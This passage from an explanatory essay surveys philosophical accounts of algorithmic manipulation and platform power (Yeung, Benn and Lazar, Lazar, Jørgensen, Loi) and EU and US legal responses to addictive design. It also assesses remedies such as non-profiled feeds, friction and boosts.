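A school cafeteria puts the fruit in the same place for every pupil. A hypernudge is more like a counter that rearranges itself for each pupil on every visit, based on what she took before and how long she looked at the cakes. The legal scholar Karen Yeung (2016) introduced the term in *‘Hypernudge’* for choice architecture that is personalised, continuously updated and applied to millions of people at once, as in a social feed. Stuart Mills (2022) reviewed later work on the idea and added prediction and hiddenness to its recurrent themes.

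Yeung argues that individual notice and consent do not settle whether such techniques are legitimate, partly because the techniques keep changing. A pupil can look at an ordinary counter and decide whether she minds the arrangement. To consent to the adaptive counter, she would have to agree in advance to arrangements that nobody has worked out yet and that may be tailored to weaknesses she doesn't know she has.

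The word "hypernudge" can suggest more control than companies have. *Automated Influence and Value Collapse* uses evidence about targeted advertising and attention to dispute the claim that users have little or no control over such influence. But even if each user can usually resist, a company that slightly influences a hundred million people may have a great deal of power.

### When the complaint belongs to a group

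Benn and Lazar (2021), in *What's Wrong with Automated Influence*, distinguish individual complaints, about what one party does to another, from structural complaints, about how a practice distributes power, knowledge and resources. They find the individual complaint against most targeted advertising fairly weak, because an advertisement is unlikely to sway any particular person and she usually loses little if it does.

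The effect on a group can still be serious. Suppose a message raises the chance that a voter stays at home by one in 500, and a campaign sends it to ten million of its opponent's supporters. About 20,000 fewer people would vote, enough to decide a close election. Benn and Lazar call this "stochastic manipulation". They think it wrongs each individual only slightly, partly because an attempt that will probably fail shows less disrespect than one that is sure to succeed. That is debatable, since a fraudster who emails ten million people hoping to fool a few hundred hardly seems to respect them more than one who picks a single victim. But their main objection is that a few people can influence so many.

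Benn and Lazar make a similar argument about data. One person's data is almost worthless, like a jigsaw piece with many duplicates, so it is hard to show that a company cheats her by taking it in exchange for a free service. But everyone's data together gives companies knowledge that elected governments can get only on the companies' terms. Benn and Lazar note that when governments wanted location data during the COVID-19 pandemic, executives at Apple and Google decided how to weigh privacy against public health.

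Structural complaints are harder to act on because no individual has a right to a particular distribution of power, so people have to decide together which one they want. These complaints don't replace individual ones. The girl who sees diet pills when she feels like a failure has a strong complaint of her own, and Benn and Lazar accept that people whose feeds have drawn them into conspiracy theories have suffered serious manipulation.

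### Lazar's three tests

Intermediary power is the power held by whoever runs the systems through which other people deal with one another and with information. In *Governing the Algorithmic City*, Lazar (2024) contrasts it with power that works from outside, such as law, which sets limits and leaves people to deal with one another within them. An intermediary forms the connection itself, so it can determine what people are able to do to one another. For example, Meta gave each avatar in its Horizon virtual world a boundary that others cannot cross, which made groping impossible instead of just forbidding it.

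Intermediaries have always had some power to arrange other people's choices. Lazar argues that digital platforms combine the adaptability of Iago, who tailored his methods to Othello but could manipulate only a few people, with the reach of language and custom, which nobody can rewrite at will. On his account, one executive can therefore change how billions of people communicate. This also makes it easier to say who should be held responsible for the results.

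Lazar does not want to abolish intermediary power, because users can harass and deceive one another and somebody has to limit that. He proposes three tests for justifying it:

- What is the power used for?
- How do its holders exercise it?
- Who holds it, and by what right?

Suppose a social network moves hostile political posts down everyone's feed. Reducing hostility is a defensible aim, so the network may pass the first test. To pass the second, it would have to publish the rule, apply it consistently and let users challenge its decisions. Lazar also thinks users must be able to resist the rule when formal channels fail. People can usually resist a law by openly refusing to do what it requires. A ranking demotes posts without users' knowledge, so they can't refuse it in the same way.

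The third test is whether the people subject to the power have authorised it through democratic procedures. Lazar argues that the Oversight Board, which reviews Facebook's content decisions, fails this test. He considers its decisions often reasonable and its procedures impeccable, but it has authority only because Facebook chose to create it. He thinks this matters because people disagree about right and wrong, and someone who appoints himself to settle their disputes fails to treat them as equals.

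The tests are strictest for governing, which means setting and enforcing a community's norms. Lazar counts blocking copyright infringement as governing but treats targeted advertising as a different kind of influence. By that distinction, autoplay doesn't govern anyone, because it doesn't set or enforce norms among users. The third test is therefore more useful for judging how posts are ranked than for judging autoplay in the case of the woman on the sofa.

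This test is also very hard to pass. A platform's users may live in a hundred countries and share no institutions that would let them authorise anything, a difficulty Lazar acknowledges. Handing the power to governments would not easily solve the problem. Benn and Lazar think that giving states the same access to people's digital lives would be even worse than leaving it with companies.

### Starting from the people affected

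Jørgensen (2023), in *Just Governance and the Right to the Algorithmic City*, comments on Lazar's lectures and suggests starting from the governed instead of the governors. Following feminist political philosophers such as Iris Marion Young, Jørgensen asks which opportunities people need to avoid oppression. Any restriction of those opportunities then needs justification, whether the restriction comes from a state, a company or the uncoordinated behaviour of many people.

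Jørgensen also thinks Lazar exaggerates the difference between law and software. Law can remove options without forbidding anything. American women could not have credit in their own names until 1974, and they couldn't defy that exclusion as they might have defied a ban, because a credit account exists only if others recognise it. Jørgensen calls such options "formally social". Other examples are marriage and a video call on a particular app.

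Other options, such as speech, are generic, meaning people can use them for many purposes. It is hard to block only some of these uses, online or offline. During protests in China in 2022, users got past censorship filters by posting long blocks of text that repeated the words for "good", "yes" and "correct". So although a platform can remove its video-call button completely, it will struggle to allow comments while preventing criticism.

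This approach helps in the case of the musician who gets all her bookings through one app. Lazar's third test concerns who may set the ranking that decides how many people see her posts. Jørgensen asks what she needs so that a change in the ranking cannot ruin her. One answer might be a reliable way to reach her existing followers. Jørgensen adapts the philosopher Quill Kukla's idea of a right to the city, which includes a say in shaping shared spaces as well as access to them.

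### Three principles for platforms

Loi and colleagues offer principles that a designer could apply without waiting for democratic authorisation. They distinguish educative nudges, which improve people's understanding or self-control, from nudges that exploit mental short cuts. The website stickK, for instance, lets people pledge money that they lose if they miss a goal, such as giving up smoking. They choose the arrangement and keep control of it. A default that works through inertia gives its designer a power over users that they do not have over the designer. Loi and colleagues assume that unequal power is unjust unless something justifies it, and propose three principles, loosely based on John Rawls's theory of justice:

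1. The harm principle: a choice architecture must not significantly increase any user's risk of significant harm, such as a threat to security, health or dignity.
2. The non-discrimination principle: users who meet other users' relevant preferences equally well must have similar prospects of getting what the platform offers, whatever their race or other irrelevant traits.
3. The benefit principle: unequal power is just only if a less unequal arrangement would be worse for those with the least power, who in the case of nudges are the users.

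The first principle takes priority over the second, and the second over the third. Benefits count only if they belong to the platform's declared purpose, which for Facebook was to build community and "bring the world closer together".

Suppose a social network shares each user's exact location with her contacts by default, so that friends can meet. One user is hiding from a violent former partner who is still among her contacts. The default fails the harm principle even though it is convenient for millions of others, because the principle protects every user.

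The network could instead use only the user's home town, and only to suggest local groups. If that removes the danger, the second principle applies. The default would fail it if, for example, the system recommended groups run by white organisers more often than equally suitable groups run by black organisers. If there is no such bias, the next question, under the benefit principle, is whether the network needs a default at all. If asking users would produce equally good suggestions, the default is unjust, because users would lose nothing by having more control. If the suggestions work only when nearly everyone takes part, the default may be just. Passing the same data to advertisers would be unjust, because it isn't needed to bring people together.

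The benefit principle depends heavily on how a company describes its purpose. Loi and colleagues admit that such purposes are fuzzy and can change, and they ask whether Facebook's could include arranging sexual encounters. A company could justify more data collection by adopting a broader mission. The harm principle, by contrast, could forbid too much. Among millions of users, almost any popular feature will put somebody at greater risk, so the principle's reach depends largely on which increases count as significant. The company would also be applying the principles to itself, which would not satisfy Lazar's third test.

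### Power that nobody misuses

Suppose the owner of a video service learns that viewers are staying up late to watch, and turns autoplay off after 11 p.m. One of them sleeps better as a result. The next month, after poor financial results, the owner could turn autoplay back on without asking anyone.

Republican political philosophers, of whom Philip Pettit is the best known, would say she has a complaint even while she is sleeping well. ("Republican" here refers to an old tradition of thought about freedom, not to the American party.) In their view, people are unfree if someone can interfere with them at will, even if that person never does. The standard example is a slave with a kind master. Marianna Capasso takes a neo-republican approach to digital manipulation in Jongepier and Klenk's collection. On this view, a company's freedom to stop helping its users is objectionable now, whether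 or not the company ever uses it.

Lazar prefers to focus on the risk of wrongful interference rather than its mere possibility. He argues that the republican ideal conflates separate concerns about liberty, equality and collective self-determination, and that eliminating the possibility of wrongful interference is neither achievable nor desirable. A regulator strong enough to restrain the owner, for example, could also interfere with users. Republicans can reply that they object only to unchecked power, and that courts and elections can check a regulator. Their practical demands then come close to Lazar's second test. Lazar and the republicans would still disagree about an owner who has unchecked power but will almost certainly never misuse it. Lazar could object to that owner on grounds of equality, but he would have little reason to object on grounds of the woman's liberty.

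### Whether users can simply leave

The owner of a video service has little power over a user who can switch to another service tonight. Nobody can leave a state so easily, and a company that treats its users badly may lose them to a rival. Defenders of platforms can therefore argue that competition already limits platforms' power and that people who stay have accepted it.

Lazar gives three replies:

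- Leaving doesn't protect people from the effects of others' staying. Someone who deletes a social media app still lives in a country whose politics the app affects.
- Staying signals acceptance only if there is a reasonable alternative, and a choice between two badly run services gives neither of them authority. Even if one service is well run, it would be odd if its good conduct justified its rival's bad conduct.
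- "Take it or leave it" is not how equals settle the terms of their shared life.

The competition that the argument relies on may also be weak. Franck and Peitz describe how a platform can protect its position through its recommendations, for example by making sellers less prominent if they offer better terms elsewhere. Users may leave too late to discipline a company, as in Kleinberg and colleagues' model.

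The exit argument is a fair answer to many complaints about entertainment services, but a poor one to complaints about networks and marketplaces, where Lazar's questions about governing are most pressing. The woman can change video services by herself and lose little except her viewing history. If the musician leaves her app, her audience stays behind, and a better app is no use to her until they join it too.

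Making it easier to leave would help the musician, but it would not always improve how platforms treat people. Benn and Lazar warn that competition can become a race to the bottom, and Lazar adds that effective governance needs some central authority. If a network moves hostile posts down its feed, users who enjoy them can go to a rival that moves them up, and easier switching makes it riskier for the first network to keep its rule.

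## Legal tests and design remedies

People who cannot easily leave a platform can still turn to the law, but a court needs a test it can apply to evidence. A judge has to decide whether a company's use of autoplay broke a rule, even if a philosopher would call it a borderline case.

### What European law forbids

The Digital Services Act (DSA) is the European Union's main law on online platforms. Article 25, as reproduced in Prighter's *Chapter 3 (Art. 11 — 48)*, bans interfaces that deceive or manipulate users, or that otherwise materially distort or impair their ability to make free and informed decisions. The law does not define manipulation, but it gives three examples of practices on which the European Commission may issue guidelines: making one option more prominent, asking again for a choice the user has already made, and making a service harder to leave than to join. The app that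 asks every day about notifications seems to fit the second example, although it is hard to classify under most philosophical definitions of manipulation. The company might answer that someone who taps "not now" hasn't made a choice yet, but users can't refuse outright because the company left out a "no" button.

Article 25 does not apply to practices already covered by EU law on unfair commercial practices or data protection, so it excludes many tricks that involve a purchase or a consent box. It also applies only to online platforms, meaning services that publish what their users post. Netflix chooses its own catalogue, so its autoplay falls under consumer law instead.

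The Commission's first fine under the DSA, €120 million against X in December 2025, was partly for a deceptive interface. X's blue tick had once shown that the company had checked who owned an account, but by then anyone could buy one. Other breaches may be common. EDRi's *New research shows online platforms use manipulative design to influence users* (2025) reports that the Dutch campaign group Bits of Freedom found designs that steer users to the company's advantage on Facebook, Snapchat, TikTok, Shein, Zalando and Booking.com.

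Two articles deal with recommender systems. Article 27 requires platforms to explain in their terms and conditions which criteria matter most in their ranking, and why. If a platform offers several rankings, it must let users switch between them at any time, using a control close to the feed. Article 38 requires platforms and search engines with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU to offer a version of each recommender system that does not use profiling. Profiling means using personal data automatically to assess or predict things about someone, such as her interests. Amazon asked the EU's General Court to exempt it from this duty and lost, according to CURIA's *Amazon EU Sarl* (2025).

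In the text published by the Council of the EU, Articles 34 and 35 require the largest services to assess at least once a year whether their design, including their recommender systems, creates "systemic risks". These include harm to fundamental rights, elections, minors and people's physical and mental well-being. The services must then take "reasonable, proportionate and effective" measures against the risks they find. These duties apply without proof of the company's intent or of harm to a particular user.

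The AI Act is a separate EU law, and its Article 5 has banned certain uses of AI since February 2025. One ban covers systems that use subliminal, purposefully manipulative or deceptive techniques. It applies if three further conditions hold:

- The technique aims to distort people's behaviour materially, or has that effect, by appreciably impairing their ability to make an informed decision.
- It leads someone to a decision they would not otherwise have made.
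- The decision causes significant harm, or is reasonably likely to.

Article 5 also bans systems that materially distort behaviour by exploiting vulnerabilities due to age, disability or a specific social or economic situation, again if significant harm is likely.

Neither ban would probably apply to Alice's feed, which showed her party photos before an advertisement for concert tickets, because she lost only the price of two tickets. The bans could apply even if nobody planned the manipulation, since the law covers effects as well as aims, and the Commission accepts in its guidelines that a system can learn manipulative techniques without anyone intending it. A man whose feed filled with betting videos after he lost his job has a stronger case, because his vulnerability comes from his economic situation and he could lose his savings.

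| Provision | Closest account of the wrong | What it leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| DSA Article 25 | Impairing reason, without the need for intention | Services that are not platforms, and practices under other laws |
| DSA Articles 27 and 38 | Hidden influence | Influence that works in the open |
| DSA Articles 34 and 35 | Graff's negligence | Disrespect that harms nobody on a large scale |
| AI Act, manipulative techniques | Impairing reason, plus harm | Manipulation with minor or good results |
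| AI Act, vulnerabilities | Rudinow's pressure on a known weakness | Passing moods, and limits that everyone shares |

The harm requirement is the largest departure from the philosophical accounts, most of which allow that someone can be manipulated for her own good. It keeps regulators from policing everyday influence, such as shop window displays or a friend's tact. It also lets a company manipulate millions of people slightly, the case that worries Benn and Lazar, as long as none of them is seriously harmed. The AI Act's preamble partly addresses this gap by counting harms that accumulate over time.

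### The cases against TikTok and Meta

In 2026 the Commission used Articles 34 and 35 to challenge the design of whole services. It announced preliminary findings, which are accusations that a company can contest before any decision.

The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in February concerned infinite scroll, autoplay, push notifications and the personalised recommender system. According to *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok's addictive design in breach* (2026), TikTok had disregarded signs of compulsive use, such as how often people opened the app and how long minors spent on it at night. The Commission also found that TikTok's screen-time tools were easy to dismiss and that its parental controls took parents time and skill to use. It wanted TikTok to disable infinite scroll "over time", add effective breaks and adapt the recommender system. TikTok rejected the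 findings and, Stokel-Walker reports, promised to challenge them by every means available.

The European Commission accused Meta of much the same in July. *Commission preliminarily finds the addictive design of Instagram and Facebook in breach* (2026) goes further on remedies by suggesting that Meta turn off autoplay and infinite scroll by default and make its recommender system "less engagement-oriented". Meta has the right to inspect the files and reply in writing.

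In November the European Commission turned to TikTok's recommendations. Its *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach* describes a "rabbit hole effect", in which a user who responds to videos about sadness, isolation or body image gets more and more of them. Martin (2026) reports in *EU accuses TikTok of trapping users in harmful ‘rabbit holes’* that investigators analysed about 20,000 videos and deliberately concentrated on ones that broke neither the law nor TikTok's rules. Several hundred videos in a row about what somebody eats in a day may be harmful even if a single one is not. TikTok did not immediately comment.

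TikTok had already identified this risk and uses "dispersion" models to break up runs of similar videos. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, examined the company's 2025 risk assessment and found that TikTok rated the remaining risk as medium, partly based on how many rule-breaking videos it had removed. Dispersion deals with videos that break no rules, so the removals don't show whether users still see many videos on the same theme in a row.

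The legal basis for the cases is disputed. In Verfassungsblog's *Press-Release Governance* (2026), Julian Morgan agrees that addictive design does harm but argues that a company must be able to foresee what the law demands before an authority can punish it. Articles 34 and 35 mention neither autoplay nor infinite scroll, and the Commission has not published guidelines on addictive design, though it could have. This objection is stronger against the remedies than against the accusations. Article 34 names mental well-being and recommender systems, so a large platform could foresee that it had to look at night-time use by children, but it could hardly have worked out from the text that autoplay must be off by default.

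None of the findings is final. The case against X took about 17 months to go from preliminary findings to a fine. Assuming a similar pace, Morgan expects any decision on TikTok or Meta to come in 2027 or later, followed by years of appeals. Fines can reach 6 per cent of worldwide annual turnover.

### The proposed Digital Fairness Act

New legislation could settle some of these doubts. Fernandes and Palumbo (2026), in *From Buzzword to Legal Category*, note that two recent Commission proposals, the KIDS Act and the Digital Fairness Act, are the first to use the term "addictive design" in the operative provisions of an EU legislative text. The Commission proposed the KIDS Act in September and published the Digital Fairness Act on 11 November. The European Parliament and the member states' governments have yet to consider the Digital Fairness Act.

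Article 10 of the Digital Fairness Act would extend the ban on deceptive and manipulative interfaces to every business with an online interface, including Netflix (EU Internet Law & Policy Blog, *The Digital Fairness Act*, 2026). A blacklist would prohibit ten specific designs outright, among them fake notifications and repeated attempts to get people to reverse a decision.

Autoplay, uninterrupted scrolling and streaks that reward daily use would get milder treatment. Under Article 17, companies would mainly have to let users switch them off. Domínguez de Olazábal (2026), an adviser at a digital rights group, points out in *The EU Promises Digital Fairness* that the Commission considered having such features off by default but rejected the idea, partly to avoid disrupting business models and consumers' experience. She compares the likely result to cookie banners and fears that companies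 will cite this option as a defence against accusations of manipulation.

The proposal would make it easier to complain about lost time. Consumer law protects people's "transactional decisions", and the proposal clarifies that continuing to use a service is one of them. Sibony, Esposito and colleagues (2026) welcome this in *Assessing the EU Digital Fairness Act and Its Promise of Consumer Protection*. The woman on the sofa makes such a decision each time an episode starts, though she pays nothing extra. Sibony and colleagues also welcome the recognition that personal circumstances can make anyone vulnerable, but the wording covers only circumstances grave enough to impair the consumer's judgement. Bereavement would presumably qualify, while ordinary tiredness at midnight might not.

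The diet-pill advert shows another gap. The proposal would ban advertising based on profiling if the advertiser knows with reasonable certainty that the target is a minor, or if the advertiser uses sensitive data such as health records. The Commission's impact assessment had favoured a wider ban on personalised advertising that exploits vulnerabilities, but the article on advertising does not include it. An adult who felt like a failure would therefore have less protection than a girl who felt the same way.

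### Sunstein's right and the American cases

Sunstein argues that people have a moral right not to be manipulated, by governments as well as companies. He is more cautious about a legal right, because "manipulation" is vague and a general ban, like one on lying or unkindness, could cover much of ordinary life. He therefore proposes starting with particular practices, especially manipulation that takes people's money or commits them to something without their real agreement, which he calls a form of theft.

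Hidden fees and subscriptions that are hard to cancel fit this description well, and the blacklist in the Digital Fairness Act follows a similar strategy. Autoplay would be a poor place to start, because it takes viewers' time rather than their money and they disagree about whether they want it. A list of practices also goes out of date quickly, so the Commission's proposal lets the Commission add new designs without a new law.

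American plaintiffs have relied mostly on negligence and product liability, and they face two obstacles. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act protects platforms from liability for publishing what their users post, and the First Amendment protects speech, which may include ranking. In November 2023 Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers, a federal judge in California, assessed the disputed features individually. She allowed claims about weak parental controls, accounts that are hard to delete and the lack of tools for limiting one's own use, but ruled out design claims about endless feeds and engagement algorithms because she considered those to be publishing decisions. This is awkward for critics of recommender systems, because the ruling protects the feed itself from design claims.

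The Supreme Court held in *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024) that a platform engages in expression when it arranges posts according to its own content standards. It left open whether this also applies to a feed that responds only to users' behaviour. In 2025 a federal appeals court let stand most of a California law that restricts personalised feeds for minors unless a parent consents.

In March 2026 a Los Angeles jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in the design of their services, in a case brought by a young woman who had used them since childhood. TikTok had settled before the trial. A verdict like this puts pressure on companies but does not bind other courts. TikTok also settled with Alabama. A Commission official told Martin that this settlement "does not go as deep" into the recommender system as the European case.

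### Disclosure and explanations

Disclosure interrupts influence that depends on people's ignorance, such as the hotel's false "only two left" claim. It can have a strong effect if it reveals that a system is working against the user, as it did in the experiment by Smith and colleagues. Less pointed disclosures have much less effect. In a 2025 experiment by Isabel Gallegos and colleagues, labelling a policy message as written by AI did not make it less persuasive. In 2018 Hendrik Bruns and colleagues told people in a laboratory that a preset donation to climate protection might influence them, and the preset amount worked about as well as it did without the warning.

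Article 27 requires explanations in the terms and conditions, where few people will read them. An explanation beside each item would be more useful. In Brown's example, Farah would not have thought she was a conservative if a note had told her that the posts reflected where she lived. But it is hard to give a short, true explanation for a social feed, and a company can mention whichever factor sounds best.

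### Feeds that do not use profiling

A feed without profiling does not use a person's past behaviour to choose what she sees next, so the system cannot learn her weaknesses or benefit from changing her tastes. The chronological feed in Guess and colleagues' experiment reduced use but contained more untrustworthy content. The remedy does not change the interface, so the feed can still scroll endlessly. The remedy may also do little for someone who already follows the accounts that an earlier ranking led her to.

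The greater weakness is that users have to choose the non-profiled feed, and keep choosing it. Bits of Freedom took Meta to court in Amsterdam because Facebook and Instagram returned people to the profiled feed after they had switched. In October 2025 the court ordered Meta to make the non-profiled feed easy to reach and to remember the user's choice. It treated the constant resetting as a prohibited dark pattern, which shows how Article 25 can support Article 38.

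### Ranking by what people say they want

The Commission wants TikTok to rely on what users explicitly say they want, not on signals such as viewing time. TikTok would then no longer infer what people value from what they do. An experiment by Milli and colleagues suggests that this change would make feeds less angry, though not necessarily fairer to the other political side.

How much a new ranking term changes a feed depends on its weight. In the earlier example, a stranger's angry post about a school closure scored 1.50 points and a friend's holiday photo scored 1.05. Suppose the company adds a term for the probability that the user would say she wants more posts like this one, and estimates it at 0.8 for the photo and 0.3 for the school post. With a weight of 0.5 on the new term, the school post still ranks higher, by 1.65 to 1.45. The photo ranks higher only if the weight exceeds 0.9.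 A company could therefore say truthfully that it uses stated preferences while every feed stays in the same order. The KIDS Act would stop platforms from relying solely on engagement signals to recommend content to children, but a platform might be able to comply by adding a term with too little weight to change the order.

Stated preferences have problems too. Most users will never fill in a survey, so the system must predict their answers from those of people who did. People also describe the viewer they would like to be, so someone who asks for documentaries at noon may be bored by them that evening.

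### Controls, defaults and friction

Controls let a user correct the system's profile of her or switch off a feature that exploits her inertia. Brown supports them, but they often work badly. In 2022 Mozilla studied more than 20,000 YouTube users who had installed its browser extension. The "not interested" button prevented only about 11 per cent of unwanted recommendations, and "don't recommend channel" prevented 43 per cent. The Commission alleges that TikTok's "not interested" button stops working after a while and that refreshing the feed helps only briefly.

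Uptake is also low. The Washington Post reported in 2024 that fewer than 10 per cent of teenagers on Instagram had parental supervision switched on at the end of 2022, and that few of their parents had changed any settings. Companies tend to report how many people use such tools, as Isola found in TikTok's assessment, but not what difference the tools make. But according to internal TikTok documents that NPR described in 2024, a prompt after 60 minutes reduced teenagers' average use from about 108.5 minutes a day to 107.

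Low uptake of tools for limiting use does not prove that people are content with their habits. Most people in Allcott and colleagues' phone experiment did limit themselves once the researchers gave them a tool. This is why the dispute over Article 17 matters, since people tend to keep whichever setting they are given first. In an invented example, autoplay keeps 300 viewers up for an hour longer than they intended. If it is on by default and 5 per cent of them turn it off, they save 15 hours of sleep in total. If it is off by default and 20 per cent turn it on, the other viewers save 240 hours.

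Friction means adding a small effort or delay, which gives a person time to notice what she is doing. The Netflix trial suggests that a pause of less than half a minute can be enough. The app one sec makes people wait before a chosen app opens, then asks whether they still want to open it. In a 2023 study of 280 users, David Grüning and colleagues found that people gave up 36 per cent of their attempts to open the chosen app. By the sixth week they also tried to open it 37 per cent less often than in the first. A follow-up experiment found that the option not to open the app helped most and the delay helped somewhat, while a message urging people to reflect did not reduce use.

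These users had installed the app because they wanted to cut down. If a regulator imposed friction on everyone, it would also affect people who are happy with their viewing, and they may learn to dismiss it without reading. Friction can harm people too, as when companies use it to make subscriptions hard to cancel.

### Boosts

The psychologist Ralph Hertwig and the philosopher Till Grüne-Yanoff distinguish nudges, which rearrange people's options, from boosts, which train their judgement. People can use a new skill on other services, whereas a nudge usually stops working once it is removed. A boost also needs people's cooperation, so it is hard to impose secretly. Gigerenzer's advice to present medical risks as numbers of patients is an early example of a boost.

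Boosts counter influence by helping people recognise it. In 2021 Lorenz-Spreen, Hertwig and colleagues asked people to pick out advertisements aimed at their own personality. Those who had first filled in a short questionnaire about the relevant trait were up to 26 percentage points more accurate. In 2022 Roozenbeek and colleagues ran short videos about manipulative techniques as advertisements on YouTube, and viewers became about 5 per cent better at recognising the techniques.

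Neither result shows that people then made better decisions, since someone can recognise a technique and still not resist it. Training also takes time, and the people who most need help have the least of it. A company can test new designs faster than anyone can teach people to spot them. In Gao and Ma's model, if only some users become more careful, the others may even get worse recommendations.

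Boosts look more promising against lapses of self-control when they teach people to change their own surroundings. Knowing how autoplay works does little for the woman on the sofa at midnight, but she could use that knowledge in the afternoon to set the television to stop at eleven, as long as the service offers such a setting and does not let her cancel it with one tap.
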